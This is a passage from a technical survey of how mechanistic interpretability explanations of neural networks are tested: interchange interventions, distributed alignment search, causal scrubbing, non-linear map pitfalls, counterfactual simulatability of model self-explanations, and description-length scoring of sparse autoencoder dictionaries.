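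These tests measure how readable and editable the components are, but a decomposition could survive adversarial removal even if its components were neither. Poor tuning might also explain the poor results. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity setting for every model, while Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as one of the most sensitive and say that it often needs tuning. But a version that adjusted the setting automatically did no better, so tuning it by hand may not be enough to fix the method.

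### Which decompositions can take the test

The test requires components that add up to the original weights, so setting every mask to 1 gives the original network. Setting the masks of the unimportant components to 0 gives the explanation, and all other mask settings give networks in between.

A transcoder offers no such range, because its features replace the MLP and switching them all on produces something the original MLP never computed. A feature that is off on a given input already contributes nothing, so removing it has no effect, and switching it on means choosing a value for it. Cao and colleagues adapted the random version of the test to a transcoder by switching on some of the inactive features at random during training. They could not adapt the adversarial version without changing the architecture. Training with even the random version made the transcoder's features for Qwen-3-8B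 much worse, and success at finding the odd one out fell from 60% to 22%. This is weak evidence about whether the original features were right, because a transcoder does not specify what should happen when its inactive features are on.

Neurons do meet the requirement. The matrix that maps an MLP's hidden values back to the residual stream has one column for each neuron. Each column is a rank-one component, and together they make up the matrix exactly. To compute the faithfulness score for neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside the circuit to its average, which is only one combination. An adversary could instead search for the most damaging combination by choosing how much of each outside neuron's column to remove.

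## Do interventions come out as the explanation says?

Removing parts of a network tests whether an explanation has left out anything important, but it doesn't show what the remaining parts represent. Researchers can test the two-step explanation of the Dallas question more specifically by running the model on the same question about Oakland, recording the activations that are supposed to hold the state, and putting them into the run about Dallas. If those activations do hold the state, the answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The swap shouldn't work in a network that stores Dallas and Austin as a pair. This method also tests the English labels, which performance recovery ignores, because a unit labelled "Texas" should change the answer as Texas would.

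Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The base is the input whose run they alter, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. They usually write the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables, so they can make the same swap in the algorithm and know exactly what the network should do.

### One swap by hand

In a common test case, the task is to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), that is, whether both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. The obvious algorithm first computes whether a = b and whether c = d, then outputs "yes" if the two results match.

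Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a tiny network for this task. Its first layer has four hidden values:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad h_4=\max(0,d-c).$$

If every input is 0 or 1, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 when a = b, and one of them is 1 otherwise. Let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$. The later layers compute

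$$y=\max\big(0,\;|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big),$$

and the network's answer is "yes" when $y=0$. The proposed explanation is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold the result of a = b, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold the result of c = d.

| Run | Inputs a, b, c, d | Hidden values | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

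In the algorithm, the swap replaces "a = b is true" with "a = b is false". Since c = d is also false in the base input, the two results now match and the answer should be "yes". The network also outputs "yes" after the swap, although it output "no" for both original inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the explanation is right on all of them. A different explanation might claim that $h_1$ alone holds the result of a = b. In the example, $h_1$ is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, and the network still outputs "no" when the algorithm outputs "yes". Over all 256 pairs, this explanation has an IIA of 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

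An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of values in the network, along with a function that translates those values into the variable's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ under consideration. Here $N_i(x)$ is the state of the network under the intervention, $\tau$ translates network states into algorithm states, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes. IIA measures how nearly this holds for the outputs, using only values that the network reaches on real inputs.

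### Learning where to swap

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. If a swap fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early work, in which people had to guess which alignments to test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that a good explanation can fail when one swaps individual neurons. Their example network computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden values are $h_1=0.94p-0.34q$ and $h_2=0.34p+0.94q$, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the answer "true", but replacing $h_1$ gives 0.60 +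 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates it back, replaces the first coordinate and rotates it forward again, the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. It multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

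$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Rotation loses no information, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a causal abstraction carries over to any one-to-one redescription of the network.

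On a network trained for the equality task, the method found an alignment with 100% IIA, and the aligned coordinates held the equality relations themselves. The method also reached 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the coordinates held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Replacing both words with those from another input also replaces their relation, so IIA can't distinguish the two cases. A perfect score therefore shows that the coordinates determine the relation, but not that the network has already computed it at that point.

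### Swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the answer changes as predicted. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed the complementary test of making every swap that should leave the behavior unchanged.

Suppose a model is meant to detect whether the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows A's output to be replaced with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the claimed feature has the same value, then does the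 same for the parts that feed into that part. All the swaps happen in one run, and the score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

The swaps use activations from other inputs because replacing activations with zeros or averages can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. An activation from another input stays within the usual range but doesn't depend on the current input.

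Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open ones as closed ones, and that a third head checks the nesting. The test recovered 88% of performance when the hypothesis included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included one for the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. With both accounts, a single run could combine activations from as many as 51 inputs. On this scale, 100% is the original model's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, so even the 88% version probably has a far higher loss than the original.

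They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. On a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. Revisions raised this to 86%, mostly by letting information flow along more paths. Each added path rules out some swaps, which makes the test easier. A hypothesis that the whole network uses the whole input permits no swaps and recovers everything, so the score means little unless you also know how specific the hypothesis is.

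Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the dataset, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Some networks have a circuit that suppresses a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. A hypothesis that omits this circuit can score too well on inputs where the rule works, because the swaps weaken the suppression. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would lower its score most.

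Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later called the metric by far the most reasonable one and said that its negative results had led the team to give up interpretability. He thought others had avoided the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Someone pointed out in reply that it had worked fairly well on small models, where an existing explanation of modular arithmetic held up. Someone on the team also commented that they regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores.

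### With a free choice of map, everything passes

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one map between the network's activations and a new set of coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a circuit that shows the danger of allowing any such map. It computes $u$, which is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, and separately computes the answer $z$ in a single step from all four inputs. It outputs $z$ and ignores $u$, so it doesn't use the two-step algorithm.

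We can also describe the circuit's state by two new coordinates, $B_1=u$ and $B_2$, which is 1 if $u=z$ and 0 otherwise. These preserve all the information, since $z$ is 1 exactly when $B_1=B_2$. On the base input from the table, $u=1$ and $z=0$, so $B_1=1$ and $B_2=0$. Replacing $B_1$ with the source's value of 0 makes both coordinates 0, which translates back to $u=0$ and $z=1$. The circuit then outputs "yes", as the two-step algorithm requires, and its output is correct for all 256 pairs, but the final comparison happens in the translation rather than in the circuit.

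Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result. It has five conditions:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer (injectivity).
- At every layer, for each possible answer, there are activations that would make the later layers give it (surjectivity).
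- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has a map that gives it perfect IIA. Earlier work had shown only that some incompatible algorithms can align with the same network.

The proof relies on the list of inputs being countable while the values of a single coordinate form a continuum. The map can therefore give each input a unique number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute any variable of the algorithm, even one the network never computes. A swap puts the source's number in one coordinate and leaves the base's numbers in the others. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. By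 surjectivity, some of these make the later layers give the answer that the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many of them, so each combination can have its own and the map stays one-to-one. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

The map is in effect a lookup table for swaps, so a network that stores Dallas and Austin as a pair would pass the test for an intermediate state. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle earlier made a similar objection to loose definitions of computation, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program.

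The theorem's conditions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective if one ignores rounding. Surjectivity can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that language models can still produce all their tokens in practice. A more important limit is that the theorem shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data.

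### What happened when they trained the maps

They therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on new pairs of inputs. On the equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at the first, which could suggest that the network holds the two comparisons only early on. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so that evidence about location disappeared. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing gives about 50%.

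Their other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialized models of every size.

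This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. The result is possible because IIA counts only the runs with a swap, and the map can determine what those runs produce. A random network has no mechanism for finding the recipient of a mango, so a perfect score on it is no evidence for the explanation.

For simpler maps, the results also depend on how far the model has been trained. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, while maps of one or two layers reached it only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to read. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

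Learned maps can also fail. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first input and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. The researchers think their maps were too small.

### Allowing only simple maps

The obvious remedy, allowing only linear maps or rotations, assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Using the neurons themselves as units is stricter still, since the map then has to leave the activations unchanged. Choosing which maps to allow therefore raises the same dispute as choosing units.

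It isn't settled whether language models meet the linear assumption. For example, they represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues count this as non-linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it a linear feature with several dimensions, and in 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model both stores non-linearly and uses causally. Even if no such variable exists, linear maps can still mislead.

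Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Suppose a network records the subject's gender as $g=-2$ for a man and $g=2$ for a woman, and uses a separate coordinate $n$ to choose the verb, singular if $n$ is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n=-1$ for both, and gender has no influence on the verb. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives, up to scale, the coordinates $s=g+n$ and $t=n-g$. For the man, $s=-3$ and $t=1$. For the woman, $s=1$. Replacing his $s$ with hers gives $s=1$ and $t=1$, or $g=0$ and $n=1$ in the original coordinates, so the difference in gender has changed the coordinate for number and made the verb plural.

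They call the result a parasite feature and prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1B, they find a map that makes the false rule work, consisting of a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates.

Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but they found a more troubling case involving arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which requires carrying a one. According to an explanation in a published benchmark, the model has a variable for the carry. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. No such variable had been found using rotations, but they found one using the slightly more flexible map.

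Three further results suggest that this success is spurious. Deleting the two-dimensional plane that the map uses lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model may have compensated. Within that plane, the direction that separates carry from no carry is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer, whereas the corresponding directions for subject-verb agreement line up. The same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, such as 7. This last result seems the strongest evidence, because a real carry should add only 10. The model may still represent the carry in some other form.

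In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap of this kind can work by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that reply and object instead to connecting two directions that are causally unrelated. But they define "causally unrelated" only informally. In the verb example, we know from English grammar that gender and number should be separate, but in a task that nobody understands yet, we would already have to know something about the mechanism to decide which directions are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also suspect that a sparse autoencoder could merge two such directions into one feature, which would then pass a steering test for the wrong reason.

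### Charging for complexity and testing on new inputs

One could allow complex maps but penalize them, preferring an alignment that reaches a high IIA with a simple map. This would count against the random language models, which need several non-linear layers to match what an almost linear map achieves in trained ones. But someone has to decide how to measure complexity. If each non-linear layer adds to the penalty, a straight direction gets a small penalty and an angle around a circle gets a large one, even if the network really stores the day of the week as an angle. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations had the same argument for years. They tried controls for memorization, trade-off curves and description lengths without agreeing on a solution.

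Testing the map on new inputs avoids having to set a penalty. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the mango task was low, so the map had learned something about particular names. The same kind of map had scored 100% on new sentences with familiar names, so the choice of new inputs matters a great deal. A failure counts against the explanation only if the network encodes all names in the same way, and it might well encode common names differently from rare ones. The test also misses some bad maps, since the parasite features worked on held-out examples too.

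A stricter test would change the question as well as the input. One could use questions about capitals to find where the network represents the state, then make the same swap in questions about governors. A map that had memorized capitals should fail. The false verb rule should fail a similar test because the swap above left gender at 0, halfway between man and woman, so it shouldn't reliably turn "he" into "she". But this test assumes that the network uses the same representation of the state for both questions, and a network that learned capitals and governors separately might not.

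## Does the explanation help predict behavior on new inputs?

Anyone who knows how a network works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas should have some idea of what it will answer when the question changes. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. They show an observer, who can be a person or a language model, one input and the network's answer, and ask the observer to predict the network's answer to an altered input. Then they ask again with the explanation added. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it makes these predictions much more accurate.

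Almost all the recent experiments use verbal explanations of behavior, such as a model's statement that it predicted heart disease because of the patient's age. These explanations don't describe neurons, features or weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about mechanistic claims. They are still relevant because people also read machine-written accounts of circuits to predict what a network will do, and the test can go wrong in the same ways.

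### Why the score needs a baseline

Observers are often right without an explanation. If they score 79% with one, it matters whether they would have scored 70% or 79% without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}},$$

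where $a$ is the observer's accuracy. A rise from 70% to 79% closes 0.09/0.30 = 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The same nine points close 18% of the gap if the observer starts at 50%, and 90% of it if the observer starts at 90%.

The researchers turned records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics into questions with two possible answers. In most datasets, the altered question came from another real record that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, four of them among the eighteen, predicted the answers to the altered questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for all eighteen models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11% to 37% of the gap. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%.

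The result also depends on who is predicting. The last column here follows from the two accuracies.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

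The two strongest predictors gained about five points, and the others gained 11 or 12. Normalizing narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, so a score depends on both the explanation and the predictor.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small edit changes the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. An explanation might reduce these errors just by making the original answer seem more certain, so it would help to know how accurate a predictor would be if it always repeated that answer.

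Even a perfect explanation could not close the whole gap, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always picked Qwen3-32B's most common answer would close 78% of the gap. The model's explanations closed 36%, a little under half of that maximum.

Some explanations implied the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although their count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

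### Conflicting results on self-explanation

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such benefit on messier material, mostly real conversations that they searched for odd behavior. For example, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum(max, min). An agent then made several edited versions of the prompt and sampled 30 responses to each. Renaming the parameters to a and b cut the number of wrong responses from 26 to 1, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

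The predictor reads the original exchange and estimates the probability that a given edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. None of the five predictors they tried, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did better after reading the model's own explanation of its behavior.

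The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves, using the agent's findings as examples. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. The explanations confidently described specific edits but were often wrong, and these errors did more harm to strong predictors because they already predicted well from the exchange alone.

Both studies tested explanations from Qwen3-8B, which closed 29% of the gap on the tabular questions but didn't help on the odd behaviors. Differences between models therefore can't account for the whole conflict, although only the first study let Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering. Predictor strength can't account for it either, because the untrained explanations didn't help even the weak predictors. The difference between the tasks probably matters most. A patient's record has about ten features, and an explanation that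 names the two or three that affected the model's answer helps predict its answer for a patient who differs in one of them. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names may be unable to give a comparable explanation.

There is less evidence about human observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of 14 correct predictions in 700, which closes about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy justified, which is a problem for people who are supposed to check a model.

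The kind of alteration also mattered. Accuracy rose by six points when the altered question included an extra relevant fact, and fell by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the altered question. When the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, people scored 36% without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Language models gained far more in the same study, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the weaker judge began at 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that not answering counted as an error. Some of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much people would gain.

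### What the predictor knows and what the explanation gives away

A predictor can do well without the explanation by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how text classifiers would label new passages, for example by the profession of the person described. On several datasets, a predictor given only the task and the class names scored above 70%. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test passages, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The two models may tend to make the same mistakes, or some of the supposed errors may be passages with the wrong label in the dataset.

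Explanations added little to predictors' scores. On passages about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation listed academic terms such as "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", while a sparse autoencoder's listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The second explanation is plainly more sensible, but predictors averaged 71.2% with either. Instructing predictors to simulate the classifier, instead of just labeling the passage, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors could rely less on their own judgment.

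One remedy is to replace the class names with Class_0, Class_1 and so on, so that a predictor can't answer without learning what the labels mean. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline whose explanation for every prediction was just the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real method they tested.

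Leaks can also be less obvious. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The judge's prompts contain the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage, so any explanation that quotes the passage gives the judge something to read. These were the gains in exact matches:

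| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

For Llama 3 8B, a random sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. Choosing the right sentence matters, but some of the benefit comes from seeing any of the text. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the judge was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18 when it was predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the passage or the task.

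The ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were more useful than the models' reasoning, which was about five times as long.

Swapping explanations between models is a useful control for this kind of leak. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, and the substitutes closed 31.7%. The differences for other families were smaller, at 1.7 to 3 points. Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but the substitutes gave around nine tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the model being explained.

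A predictor can also learn a model's behavior from past examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples of how edits affected one model's behavior. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior about as well as the other learned to predict its own. An explanation is therefore most impressive if it helps a predictor that has already seen many examples of the model's behavior, but few experiments test this.

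### Predictions from features and circuits

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether information from inside the network helps predict its behavior. Their predictor could choose positions in the text and see the 15 most active SAE features at each, along with machine-written labels. They scored it by the chance that it gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor scored 0.814 without the features and 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 0.793 to 0.746. Allowing more requests or showing more positions made no difference.

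They also tried two tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences, but Opus did no better with them. One tool made Opus more inclined to predict no effect, so the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

The same tool's descriptions may be missing the causal link. They usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior in question, but almost never connected the two. For 479 edits that changed the behavior, a judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in only three cases. Lists of active features have a similar gap, since their labels usually leave out how a feature affects the output.

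A circuit includes such connections, so the natural next experiment would be to give the predictor one. Karvonen and colleagues mention that causal questions may require access to circuits or weights, but they tested only tools that read activations. They also barred the predictor from intervening on the network, because steering the network could come close to running the edited prompt and looking at the answer.

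Researchers can also predict behavior by running only the circuit on the new input, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their six "crown" components on a second sentence. This avoids relying on an observer who already knows the answer. But it doesn't test the English labels, and a lookup table would pass on any input it has stored.

### Inputs of a new kind

Most of these experiments change the input in familiar ways, by using another patient or another question about the same passage. New inputs of the same kind can expose an explanation that only fits the examples used to write it, or that scored better than many others by luck. But they can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behavior on all inputs of that kind.

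Suppose one network stores the state capital for every real American city, while another first finds the city's state and then that state's capital. The two will agree on any new question about a real city's state capital. To tell them apart, one could invent a town called Quillford, state in the prompt that it is in Texas, and ask for the capital of its state. The second network could answer "Austin" by using the state given in the prompt, but the first has no entry for Quillford.

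In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A counting rule accepts any string with as many open parentheses as closed ones. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closed parentheses never outnumber open ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either rule and classify them all correctly. The rules disagree on the string "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two of each symbol, but the nesting rule rejects it because closed parentheses outnumber open ones after the third symbol.

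All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On strings that separate the rules, most of them followed either counting or nesting fairly consistently. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closed parentheses outnumber open ones so far from positions where they don't. In "())(", such a head would give the third symbol clearly more or clearly less attention than the others. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the strings that separate the rules.

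One could have predicted some of this without looking inside the models, since those with one layer never learned the nesting rule. But the attention patterns improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of layers and the other training settings. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions.

Surprisingly, removing the heads showed that some kinds that predicted the nesting rule worked against it, so the models followed the rule in spite of them. In the English models, removing the heads left behavior on the new sentences unchanged. An internal pattern can thus be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. Good predictions support the claim that a model follows the nesting rule, but they don't show that these heads implement it.

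Li and colleagues describe this kind of prediction as rare in interpretability. They cite one study that used a model's attention patterns to design an illusion that would fool it, and another that found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features did. Their own method relies on comparing many models to show that the pattern and the rule go together. Someone studying a single large model can't make that comparison and may not know which rules to consider.

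Even in this simple task, a group of one-layer models followed a third rule on new strings, accepting every string that began with an open parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues think the models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. An explanation that left out the first symbol could therefore predict these models' answers on every familiar string but fail on the new ones, where the first symbol decides the answer.

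## How is the length of an explanation measured?

A lookup table can explain a network by predicting every answer it stores, but it tends to be long. Suppose that for each of 1,000 cities, a network can answer 10 questions about the city's state, such as what its capital is or who its governor is. A table of all the answers needs 10,000 entries. An explanation that first finds the state needs 1,000 entries for the cities and 500 for the facts about 50 states. For capitals alone, though, the table is shorter, with 1,000 entries compared to 1,050. Description length scores an explanation by counting the bits needed to state it and correct its errors.

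### Paying for the rule and for its errors

The standard method is a two-part code, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains with curves drawn through points on a graph. The total length of data $D$ under a hypothesis $H$ is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to recover the data from it, which mostly means correcting its errors. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors. A curve through every point leaves no errors but can need as many coefficients as there are points. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total.

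A short description is evidence of structure because few sequences have one. A one-line program can print "0001" 2,500 times, but a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than $2^{n-20}$ descriptions have under $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one in a million of the $2^n$ sequences of $n$ bits can shrink by more than 20 bits. This argument assumes that someone chose the code before seeing the sequence, because otherwise they could have given that sequence a short name.

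Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs by imagining that we send a network's activations to a friend. We send the decoder once. Then, for each token, we tell the friend which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, and the friend rebuilds the activation to within an agreed error.

### Two dictionaries

For a dictionary of $N$ entries with $k$ active and $b$ bits for each value, the cost per token is

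$$\log_2\binom{N}{k} + kb.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $k$ entries from $N$, so its logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which entries are active. Here are two dictionaries for activations of 768 numbers, on the assumption that both leave the same error:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Active entries per token | 32 | 16 |
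| Bits to say which are active | 330 | 276 |
| Bits for their values, at 8 each | 256 | 128 |
| Total bits per token | 586 | 404 |
| Bits to send the decoder once, at 8 per number | 0.10 billion | 6.44 billion |

Whether A or B is shorter depends on how much text the researcher decides to describe. B uses about 180 fewer bits per token than A, but its decoder takes 6.34 billion more bits, so B is shorter overall only beyond about 35 million tokens. On a test of one million tokens, A takes 687 bits per token and B takes 6,846, including each token's share of the decoder. On 500 million tokens, the amount Bushnaq and colleagues used to train their transcoders, A takes 587 bits per token and B takes 417.

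It also depends on A and B having equal errors. If the errors look like random noise spread evenly over the 768 numbers, reducing the squared error by a factor of $r$ takes about $384\log_2 r$ bits per token. If B's squared error were 39% larger than A's, correcting the difference would take as many bits as B saves. Halving the size of A's errors would take 768 bits, more than A's code does.

### Does the dictionary count?

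Some researchers leave out the length of the dictionary. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the dictionary as shared infrastructure and counts only the code for each activation. This is reasonable for a fixed dictionary and a very large dataset, because the dictionary then adds close to zero bits per token, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data.

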